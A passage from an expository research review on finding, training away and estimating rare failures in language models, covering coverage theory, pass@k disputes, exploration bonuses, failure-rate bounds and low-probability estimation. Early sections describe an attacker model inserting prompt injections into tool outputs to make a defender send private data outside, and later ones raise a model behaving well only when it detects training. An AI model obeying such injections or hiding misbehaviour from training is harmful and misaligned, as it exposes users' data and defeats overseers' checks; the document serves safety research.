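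In a typical round, the defending model begins an ordinary task, and the training system pauses it at a tool call. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. It can test attacks on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. If the attack is valid, the system inserts it into the tool's output and resumes the defender. GPT-Red receives a reward if the attack works, and the defender receives one for resisting it and finishing the original task. Rewarding the defender for finishing the task keeps it from learning to treat every web page as an attack.

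Wallace and colleagues made two design choices relevant to coverage. First, their attacker keeps learning, so the states it produces change as the defender improves. Earlier safety training often used a fixed set of attacks, and they say that models quickly overfit to the patterns in such sets while remaining vulnerable to new attacks. Second, their attacker sees the results of its attempts. In a test with an untrained attacker, refining one attack over successive attempts succeeded more often than making the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of attempts.

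GPT-Red found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It also found more attacks than human testers did in a set of scenarios it hadn't trained on. GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection better than any other OpenAI model so far, but Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

If an attacker keeps changing its methods, the defender could also forget how to resist old ones. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) combines self-play with a store of past failures and reuses them in later training. The defender therefore keeps training on corrected failures after ordinary sampling would have stopped producing them.

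### What the search can't find or fix

All of these methods need a way to recognise failures. RePULSe's proposal searches for answers with low scores, so it won't look for a persuasive lie that the reward model scores highly. The larger experiments used the same reward model to count failures, so such lies would be missing from the results too. The scorer can also direct the search towards harmless faults. On ordinary prompts, the proposal often wrote nonsense, because nonsense scores badly. Adversarial training is more reliable for failures that a program can check, such as an agent deleting a directory or sending a password to the wrong address, than for flattery or subtle deception.

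The developer must also be able to create the state. GPT-Red may change one tool response or a small set of files, which covers many realistic attacks but not gradual changes over a month of work or failures that require several systems to go wrong together. Corrections may spread from the states a developer can create to those it can't, but least reliably if the model can tell a constructed situation from a real one. Adversarial prompts may also be a poor guide to accidents, because a model can learn to resist clever attackers and still mishandle an unusual error message that no attacker caused.

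Lowering the probability of one bad answer can raise that of another, because the probabilities must sum to one. An early design by Zhao, Li and colleagues had a worse version of this problem. It applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the bad answers, using the average reward of those answers as the baseline. If three bad answers score −9, −7 and −6, the average is about −7.3, so the update makes the answers that scored −7 and −6 more likely. The policy soon learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. The final version lowers the probability of every answer drawn from the target, while the ordinary reward term favours good replacements. This works as long as the scorer gives better replacements higher scores.

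A model trained to fail can be dangerous, and Zhao, Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone could steal or leak a capable proposal and use it to cause harm. They reply that anyone able to run reinforcement learning could get a similar model by reversing the reward, and that the proposal generally finds fewer bad answers as the policy improves. The first reply is less reassuring for an attacker model like GPT-Red, which took so much computing to train that few others could reproduce it. Such models can also be made without training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates unsafe versions of a model just to measure how often the original fails.

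Researchers disagree about how well searching for failures will work as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal, while Zhao, Li and colleagues expect the signal to weaken as failures become rare. Differences between their methods could explain this. GPT-Red changes the input, trains against many defenders at once, and can learn from its successes against the weaker ones. RePULSe's proposal has to find the failure among answers to a fixed prompt, starting from a model that almost never gives it. If its samples are all equally good, it has no signal to guide the search.

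## Whether training can reach behaviour the starting model almost never shows

If a model solves a problem only once in a million attempts, reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reinforce. A search for failures stalls for the same reason when a model almost never fails. Researchers have studied rare successes much more than rare failures, mostly with maths and programming problems, where a program can check the answer. They disagree about whether training finds solutions the base model would effectively never have found, or mainly teaches the model to solve reliably what it already solved occasionally.

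### Response coverage

*Response coverage* is how much probability the base model puts on good answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, describe it with a *coverage profile*:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the base model and $\pi$ is a source of good answers. The profile is the share of those answers that are at least $N$ times less likely under the base model than under $\pi$, so lower is better.

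Suppose each of 100 problems has one correct answer, which $\pi$ always gives. The base model gives it with probability 1/10 on 70 of the problems, 1/1,000 on 20 and 1/1,000,000 on the last 10. Then $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is 30% and $\mathrm{Cov}_{10{,}000}$ is 10%. Someone who drew 100 answers to each problem and kept the best would miss the correct one on about 28 problems. With 10,000 draws, they would miss it on about 10. The largest ratio between the two distributions is a million, and it would still be a million if all 100 problems were as hard as the last 10, but the profile would be different.

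Chen and colleagues proved that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for this procedure, known as Best-of-N, to work. For methods such as GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while average prediction error kept falling, so a model that predicts text better can be a worse starting point.

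### How many answers a learner must draw

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, proved a lower bound on the number of answers that a learner has to sample. They use the *coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between the probability of an answer under the best policy and under the base model:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^{\star}_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

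The "best" policy $\pi^{\star}_\beta$ maximises reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Leaving out constants, a learner that uses few reward labels must draw at least about

$$\min\left\{C_{\mathrm{cov}},\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\right\}$$

answers, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The second term is a cap set by the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's odds by at most $e^{R_{\max}/\beta}$, so the coefficient can never exceed that number. Suppose that one answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and the base model gives the good one with a probability of one in a billion:

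| Penalty weight β | Cap | Best policy's probability of the good answer | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.002% | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 33% | 330 million |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | almost 100% | 1 billion |

With a strong penalty, the learner needs fewer samples only because it is aiming for less.

In the proof, a single prompt has one high-reward answer, which the learner doesn't know. The learner may sample from the base model or from any reweighted version of it, but only versions very close to the right one give that answer much probability. It can search through the versions, which takes time exponential in the number of features, or sample from the base model until it draws the answer. Unlike the chain example, which was hard only for policy gradients, this bound also applies to algorithms designed to explore.

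The bound assumes a simplified model in which training adjusts only a last layer on fixed features and the learner can reach answers only by sampling them. It doesn't apply when a developer can write the answer down. It also applies to the number of answers drawn rather than the number graded. Foster and colleagues give an algorithm that draws many answers from the base model but requests a reward only when an answer's features differ enough from those of answers already graded. This helps when grading answers is more expensive than drawing them.

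They also proved that a learner that can return to partial answers may need only good coverage of each token, rather than of complete answers, if a token-by-token policy can represent the best policy. In the seven-cell corridor, for example, a complete successful run has a probability of one in a million, but each step forward has a probability of one in ten.

### Changing the starting probability

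Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the effect of coverage by changing it. They rewarded four small models for producing a particular film quotation and gave them nothing otherwise, apart from a penalty for rambling. Before this training, they fine-tuned one copy of each model to produce the quotation more often and another copy to avoid it. The percentages of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation were:

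| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Encouraged, before | Encouraged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.75 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.04 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 7.96 | 92.5 |

The copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero throughout. The unmodified models ranked in the same order after training as before. At first, a group of 16 answers had a 44% chance of including the quotation if it came from Qwen2-7B, and a 7% chance if it came from Qwen3-1.7B. Even Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps.

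Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one AIME maths problem in 3.9% of attempts, slightly more often than Qwen2-7B produced the quotation. But rewarding only correct answers raised this to just 10.2% (13 of 128 samples), so the starting probability evidently isn't the only thing that affects how much training helps.

Clay and colleagues then gave partial credit. On the maths problem, a language model awarded points for each of five steps towards the solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%. On the quotation, they gave higher rewards to text that matched the target more closely, letter by letter, and Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. They conclude that such *dense* rewards can teach behaviour that the base model has a negligible chance of producing.

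That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The successes started from rates of 0.48% and 3.9%, which are small but not negligible. The copy trained to avoid the correct maths answer gave no correct answers in 128 samples, and still gave none after training with partial credit, although its average reward rose to about 0.6. A copy trained against the answer may be harder to teach than a model that never learned it. The results fit the idea that partial credit lets a model learn one step at a time, provided that each step is likely enough to be sampled. This also requires a grader that can score each step.

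### Which tokens training promotes

To discover new behaviour, training might have to make some very unlikely tokens likely. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for such changes in two versions of Qwen2.5-32B trained by other teams, one with DAPO and one with SimpleRL, a more conservative setup. They compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position in answers the trained models had written to AIME problems.

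The base and trained models gave nearly identical token probabilities at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. Where the probabilities differed substantially, Meng and colleagues checked what probability the base model gave the trained model's top token. Only about 5% of these tokens had a base probability below 0.01 for DAPO, and almost none did for SimpleRL. The token was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

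Training therefore mostly selected among plausible tokens. But a long series of plausible tokens can still be extremely unlikely. Inserting about 38 of the SimpleRL model's tokens into each of the base model's answers was enough to raise the base model's accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. If each of those tokens had a base probability of 0.2, the base model would choose all 38 about once in 4 × 10²⁶ attempts. It might still solve the same problem with different tokens, so the rarity of one series doesn't show that the solution was out of reach.

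The few promoted tail tokens may also matter disproportionately. Of two DAPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, the one that allowed larger probability increases promoted more of these tokens. Meng and colleagues note that such promotions were more common in the stronger models.

### The dispute over pass@k

Pass@k tests whole answers, so it seems better suited to the question. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues reported that models trained with reinforcement learning solve more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but fewer when given many. They took this as evidence that training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do.

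The two curves can cross easily. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 1% to 45%. With 500 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

According to *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier studies had stopped training after a few hundred steps, before new strategies could develop, and that prolonged training reached solutions the base model had not. ProRL also periodically resets the reference model used in the penalty, so the policy can keep moving away from the starting model.

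Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, a paper that shares four authors with *ProRL*, then compared models question by question. They sampled up to 16,384 answers per question and recorded whether each model was right at least once:

| Trained model | Both solved | Gained by training | Lost by training | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
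| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-0425-1B (256 attempts, maths only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Even if the two models were identical, each would solve some questions that the other missed by chance, but gains and losses would be about equal. The difference between 175 losses and 48 gains is too large to be explained by chance. But the base model in that comparison had solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so there were fewer to gain than to lose. The trained model failed 6.8% of the questions that the base model had solved and solved 5.7% of those that the base model had failed.

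Training helped mostly on questions that both models could solve. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, an earlier ProRL model was right on 96% of single attempts and the base model on 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three kinds of puzzle, however, the trained model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested.

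Some gains don't require a correct reward. Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves at maths when trained on a narrow set of maths prompts with random rewards. The same training lowered the school maths score of a version of OLMo 3 from 86% to about 32%, although the model became more certain of its answers. Their explanation is that repetition on a few prompts strengthens whatever a model already tends to write, which was mostly right in Qwen's case.

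Supervised fine-tuning is a useful comparison because it gives the model solutions it didn't have to find. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with fine-tuning and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and fine-tuning scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, fine-tuning scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.1%. Fine-tuning had no net loss of solved questions on any of six tests, while DAPO had a net loss on four.

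### What pass@k can and cannot show

A success among $k$ samples shows that the model can produce a correct final answer, and its chance of doing so on each sample is probably not far below $1/k$. A model with no successes in 8,192 samples could still have a chance of one in 10,000, or one in a billion. Whether a behaviour counts as "new" therefore depends on the number of samples, the sampling temperature and any truncation.

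At large $k$, a model can also get answers right by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 99.97% chance of hitting the right one within 8,192 attempts. Wu and colleagues report that with that many attempts on the 2024 competition, the base model scored 93.3% and the first ProRL model 83.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. They acknowledge that a checker that looks only at the final answer can accept bad reasoning. Training made ProRL's final answers much less varied, so some of its losses may be on problems the base model solved by lucky guesses. Guessing is a weaker explanation for losses on programming tasks, where code has to pass tests.

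Pass@k also misses new methods. If a model learns a second way to solve a problem it could already solve, its score at large $k$ doesn't change.

### How common right answers crowd out rare ones

Training can make a correct answer rarer without ever penalising it. When GRPO reinforces one answer, the probabilities of the others must fall, including those of other correct answers. In a table of logits, Yao and colleagues show that sampling an answer $v$ with advantage $A$ changes the logits by

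$$\Delta z_v=\eta A\,(1-\pi(v)),\qquad \Delta z_u=-\eta A\,\pi(u)\ \text{ for every other answer } u$$

Suppose a model gives a common correct answer 50% of the time, a rare correct answer 1% of the time and a wrong answer 49% of the time, and both correct answers earn a reward of 1. If training follows the exact gradient, then by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.1%, the common correct answer has risen to 99.8% and the rare one has fallen to 0.07%. This is the rich-get-richer dynamic from Geodesic's toy model. Sampled updates can make it worse, because batches that don't contain the rare answer don't directly raise its probability.

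*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) argues that such unsampled correct answers are the main bottleneck. The more probable they are, the more an update loses by lowering their probability. The paper says that sampling all of them would take a prohibitive number of rollouts, and suggests prompting the model with different strategies to find them sooner.

The narrowing of answers also spreads from one question to another. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared all the answers a model produced over a training run with the same number of answers sampled from its base model. The model in training solved questions faster at first, but the base model eventually solved more. On questions that neither had solved, the model in training had tried fewer different answers. Those questions contributed no reward gradient, so the loss of variety must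 have come from updates on other questions.

### The two-stage account

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that training first narrows a model and later widens it. Their toy example has three actions: a common one with a decent reward, a common one with no reward, and a rare one with the best reward. At first the policy samples only the two common actions, so the decent one becomes more likely and the unrewarded one less likely, while the best action's probability hardly changes. Once the decent action dominates, the average reward is close to that action's reward, so its advantage is small. If the policy then samples the best action, that action has a large advantage and begins to replace the decent one.

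This explains how a short run could narrow a model and a long one could widen it, but only if the rare action receives a higher reward than the common one. When a checker gives 1 to every correct answer, rare and common correct solutions receive the same reward, so there is no difference in reward to start the second stage. Yao and colleagues point out that GRPO's weights for slightly outdated samples create small differences between correct answers, but these differences do not necessarily favour the rare ones. The explanation is more convincing when the common answer is only partly right, or when skills learned on easier questions carry over to harder ones.

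The evidence for a second stage is mixed. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also describes two phases, a fast rise and then a plateau, but in the plateau more than 99% of tokens changed in probability by less than 0.06 after an update. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On a set of olympiad problems, its score with 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On two harder tests, it briefly gained more solvable questions than it lost, but ended with fewer than it started with. Three hundred steps may be too few, but the ProRL models trained for much longer and still lost more than they gained.

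These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most had far fewer. The results don't settle what new behaviour a much longer training run on a much stronger model would produce.

### Keeping rare answers alive

One response is to learn only from answers that did worse than average. Pushing down wrong answers frees probability without reinforcing any particular correct one. Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 7,500 maths problems:

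| Test and number of attempts | Base model | GRPO | GRPO, negative updates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, 1 attempt | 6.4 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| AIME 2025, 256 attempts | 46.7 | 46.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, 1 attempt | 28.1 | 40.1 | 38.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, 256 attempts | 100.0 | 90.6 | 100.0 |

The AIME difference at 256 attempts is six problems out of 30. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) reports that negative-only training raises pass@k at large $k$ but consistently lowers single-attempt accuracy, and that penalising an unlikely token can sharpen the distribution. The sharpening follows from the logit rule, because penalising a token raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a policy gives one token 90% and two others 5% each, and training penalises one of the unlikely tokens. Nearly all of the logit increase goes to the top token. If the step size times the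 advantage is −0.1, the top token rises to 91.1% and the other unlikely token falls from 5% to 4.7%, although the policy never sampled it.

Another option is to reinforce correct answers less strongly. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) reweights individual tokens so that the probability of the sampled correct answers rises more slowly, which leaves more probability for other answers.

Other methods reward the model for giving answers it has rarely given before. Song and colleagues count how often each final answer to a question has appeared during training and add a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an answer seen $n$ times. Counting is practical because their questions had fewer than 50 distinct final answers on average. The bonus alone helped models solve more training questions but did not reliably improve test scores, perhaps because it kept rewarding answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting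 a constant from the bonus fixed this. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until it has appeared four times and a penalty afterwards.

They also tried penalising answers that repeat within a batch. This raised the average number of distinct answers in groups of eight answers to unsolved questions from 4.8 to 5.4. The penalty preserved variety better at the end of training than the historical count did, but the historical count was better at finding new solutions during training. Both methods need a short final answer that a program can compare, which conversations and month-long agent tasks don't have.

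Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, avoid this requirement by measuring novelty inside the network. They average the model's last-layer activity over an answer to get a vector $h_i$, then add a bonus with weight $c$:

$$r_i+c\,h_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}h_i,\qquad \Sigma=\lambda I+\sum_j h_j h_j^{\top}$$

An answer's bonus is large when few other answers in the group have vectors pointing in the same direction. If 15 of 16 answers had the same vector of length 1 and the last answer's vector was perpendicular to it, a small $\lambda$ would give the 15 a bonus of about 0.07 each and the last about 1. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with this bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256. It also didn't fall below the base model at large $k$, as the GRPO version did.

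These bonuses can move a policy step by step towards unusual answers, but they can't reward an answer that the model never produces. When coverage is close to zero, the more direct remedy is to fine-tune on examples first, as Razin and colleagues did. In Clay and colleagues' experiment, a fine-tuning mixture that was one-fifth quotation was enough to make reinforcement learning work on Qwen3-8B.

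### From rare successes to rare failures

Crowding out hurts rare solutions, but it also helps remove rare failures. If the rare answer in the three-answer example were wrong, it would end at 0.03% instead of 0.07%. Most of its decline would come from the growth of the common correct answer, not from being penalised itself.

The reduction is modest, though. With the same exact updates, a bad answer that started at one in a million would fall only to about one in 16 million by the time the common wrong answer reached 0.1%. The penalty for moving away from the base model also limits the reduction, as it did in the RePULSe experiments. In their comparison, Wu and colleagues count a question as "lost" when a model fails it thousands of times in a row, but an equally rare dangerous behaviour could still occur thousands of times a day in a popular chatbot.

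Narrowing can also make behaviour worse, because it favours actions that are already common in a state, and in a rare state those may be the bad ones. Song and colleagues' results suggest that a model's answers can become less varied on questions where it receives no useful reward. If the same happened in a state where an agent usually mishandles corrupted data, the agent would mishandle it more consistently.

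Removing failures is easier than finding solutions in one way. A model that has never solved a problem may have no good answer to reinforce, but a model that misbehaves in an unusual state can often stop, refuse or ask for help instead. If a developer can produce that state, the model probably already takes the right action there often enough for training to reinforce it. If not, a few examples can teach the action.

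Correcting rare failures is in one respect much harder than learning rare successes, because any one success is enough to start learning. If a problem has 1,000 different correct solutions, each with a probability of one in a million, the model will find one of them in about 1,000 attempts and can build on it. If a model has 1,000 different ways to fail, each just as rare, training will also meet one of them in about 1,000 attempts, but correcting it leaves the other 999 unless the correction spreads. A model that could influence its own exploration could also limit which behaviour training reaches.

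## How to tell whether a rare failure has been removed

When a developer trains a model against a failure and then stops seeing it in tests, the failure may be gone or just too rare to show up. If the original model failed once in a million attempts, a test of 300,000 attempts would have had a 74% chance of showing no failures even before the training.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

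$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes all $n$ tests, $3/n$ is a 95% upper bound on its failure rate, because a model that fails more often than that would pass all $n$ tests less than 5% of the time.

| Tests passed without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows, at 100 million decisions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 million |
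| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | one in a million | 100 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | 0.1 |

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Prompts that the developer used to fix the failure don't count, because the model has trained on them. Many answers to the same few prompts don't count as new prompts either.

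A person or program also has to recognise the failures. If an automated judge misses half of them at random, the bound doubles to $6/n$. If it always misses one kind of failure, the test gives no bound for that kind. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand would also raise about 3,000 false alarms in three million tests, compared with about three real failures if the true failure rate is one in a million.

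Most safety tests are much smaller than this, and many take only one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times at a temperature of 1.0, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate also started at 1.6% but rose only to 63.9%, so two models that look equally safe in a small test can differ in a large one.

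Some of the increase could be false alarms from the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even for a perfectly safe model. But it flagged at least one answer to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, the safest model in the experiment, so false alarms probably explain little of Llama's 74%.

### Testing from a known state

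A developer who knows where the failure occurs and can recreate that state needs far fewer tests. Suppose an agent comes across a corrupted database in one rollout in a million and used to respond by deleting it. The developer starts 3,000 rollouts from corrupted databases and sees no deletions, which bounds the failure probability there at 0.1%. Multiplying by one in a million gives a bound of one in a billion for ordinary rollouts. Showing this directly would take three billion ordinary rollouts.

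The one-in-a-million figure has to come from another source, such as logs of how people use the agent. The result also applies only to the kinds of database corruption that the test included. It doesn't help with failures in states that nobody has thought of. For those, the developer needs an estimate over the whole range of inputs.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave this problem its first formal statement for language models and called it *low probability estimation*. Given a model $M$, a precisely specified distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a yes-or-no test $C$ for the bad behaviour, the task is to estimate

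$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when the probability is too small for ordinary sampling to find.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tested estimation methods in a simple setting where the right answers could be measured. The models were transformers with one, two or four layers. The inputs were strings of tokens drawn independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code. A "failure" meant that the model's top choice was a particular token. Running about 4.3 billion random inputs identified tokens whose probability of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method then got only about 65,000 runs of the model, so ordinary sampling would usually have found nothing.

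Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. Suppose the target token appears only when three particular words stand in three particular places, each with an independent probability of 1/1,000. A random input contains all three one time in a billion. If the sampler instead puts each word in its place half the time, one input in eight contains all three, and each of these gets a weight of $8\times10^{-9}$ to correct for the change. The expected weighted average is still one in a billion, but 65,000 samples now include about 8,000 hits.

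Wu and Hilton searched for the right words by using gradients to measure how much each input token would raise the target's logit. One version of the search adjusts every position separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs with a higher target logit, so it can also find words that work only in combination.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, runs the model on ordinary inputs without searching for one that fails. It records the activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the last layer and estimates how often they would fall in the region that produces the target. The better of two such methods splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the failure needs an unusual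 first part and an unusual second part, each with a probability of one in 30,000, the real sample would contain about two of each, and recombining them would give an estimate of about one in a billion. This method assumes that the two parts are independent. The other method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

The table gives each method's typical error as a factor, calculated from the squared errors that Wu and Hilton report. A value of 5 means that estimates were typically about five times too high or too low.

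| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined activations | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, positions separate | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk gained an advantage as models got larger, presumably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. But the reported errors make every method look more accurate than it would be in practice, because Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to each method's estimates before scoring them. The fit used the known true probabilities, which a developer with a real model wouldn't have.

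### Training against the estimate

If a developer can estimate the failure probability, they can try to reduce the estimate with gradient descent. Wu and Hilton point out that with importance sampling this amounts to adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find failing inputs and the update then trains the model on them. Minimising an estimate is more general than adversarial training, because an estimate doesn't have to depend on finding a failing input.

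Wu and Hilton illustrate the difference with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. Nobody can find an input that produces a given hash, so adversarial training would have no examples to train on. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the probability of that hash, one in $2^{256}$. This is why they remain interested in activation extrapolation even though it performed worse in their experiments.

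Training could also lower the estimated probability of the failure without lowering the true probability. For instance, it could make the two parts of the activation depend on each other when the method assumes they are independent. The developer would then need a different method to check the result.

Wu and Hilton also hope to use such estimates on a model that behaves well only when it detects that it is in training. The developer would choose an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution. This would require a definition of catastrophe so strict that the model couldn't meet it by accident, and probably estimates that are accurate for probabilities far below one in a billion.

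### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied the same models and range of probabilities. They found that importance sampling often returns an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest targets. If the search never finds a failing input, every sample contributes zero, and the estimate is the same as for a model that can't fail.

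Their alternative is *multilevel splitting*, which the robot in the corridor illustrates well. The robot steps forward with a probability of 1/10 and reaches cell 7 once in a million runs. Instead of simulating whole runs, start 2,000 robots in cell 1 and count how many reach cell 2. Put 2,000 copies in cell 2, count again, and continue. If the six counts are 196, 207, 201, 189, 210 and 198, the estimate is

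$$0.098\times0.1035\times0.1005\times0.0945\times0.105\times0.099\approx0.000001$$

This takes 12,000 simulated steps and has a typical error of about 16%. With 12,000 complete runs, the chance of seeing the robot reach cell 7 even once would be only 1.2%.

For a language model, which has no cells, Parulekar and Liu measure progress by the gap between the target token's logit and the highest other logit. They start with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and set a threshold that the best 40% pass. They replace the rest with copies of those that passed, then move each copy by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that would put it below the threshold. They repeat this with higher thresholds until the target token has the highest logit. An event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 thresholds, because $0.4^{23}$ is about $7\times10^{-10}$.

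The random steps change the activations directly, since text can't change by small amounts. The method therefore needs a formula for how likely each activation is, and the result depends heavily on that formula. Parulekar and Liu use a heavy-tailed distribution. Both it and a bell curve describe ordinary activations, but the heavy-tailed distribution gives extreme values more probability. In a check on 12 targets with inputs made of random hexadecimal characters, 8% of its estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% for a bell curve. The random steps can also reach activations that no actual text would produce.

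### Scoring estimates of zero

Comparing estimators requires a penalty for each error. Wu and Hilton's main measure, the Itakura–Saito loss, is infinite when the estimate is zero, and their curve-fitting step was partly a way round this. Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, it is

$$B(p,\hat p)=\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

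The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. At $\alpha=1.5$ the two are about equally bad. At $\alpha=2$, which is nearly the Itakura–Saito loss, an estimate ten times too low costs almost five times as much as one ten times too high. The loss is also *proper*, meaning that an estimator does best on average by giving its honest estimate. The average losses, weighted so that rarer targets count equally, were:

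| Setting | Importance sampling, random walk | Importance sampling, positions separate | Recombined activations | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
| α = 1.5, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| α = 1.5, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| α = 2, 1 layer | 312,000 | 84,000 | 8 | 670 |
| α = 2, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| α = 2, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

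Splitting does as well as or better than recombining activations when the scoring penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, because its estimates are usually closer. But splitting occasionally gives estimates that are far too low, so recombining activations, which tends to overestimate, does better when underestimates are penalized more. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release would probably prefer recombining activations.

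Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but last in Parulekar and Liu's. The curve fitted to known answers had apparently hidden how often importance sampling returned zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug that had worsened the recombination method's results.

The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. A token with a probability of one in a billion appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, so its measured probability has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain targets, splitting no longer beat recombination in every model at $\alpha=1.5$, though it kept its advantage on the rarest of the remaining targets. Splitting also took 300 to 400 times as long per estimate. Parulekar and Liu don't regard the method as a way to certify that a model is safe.

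### When the answer is random too

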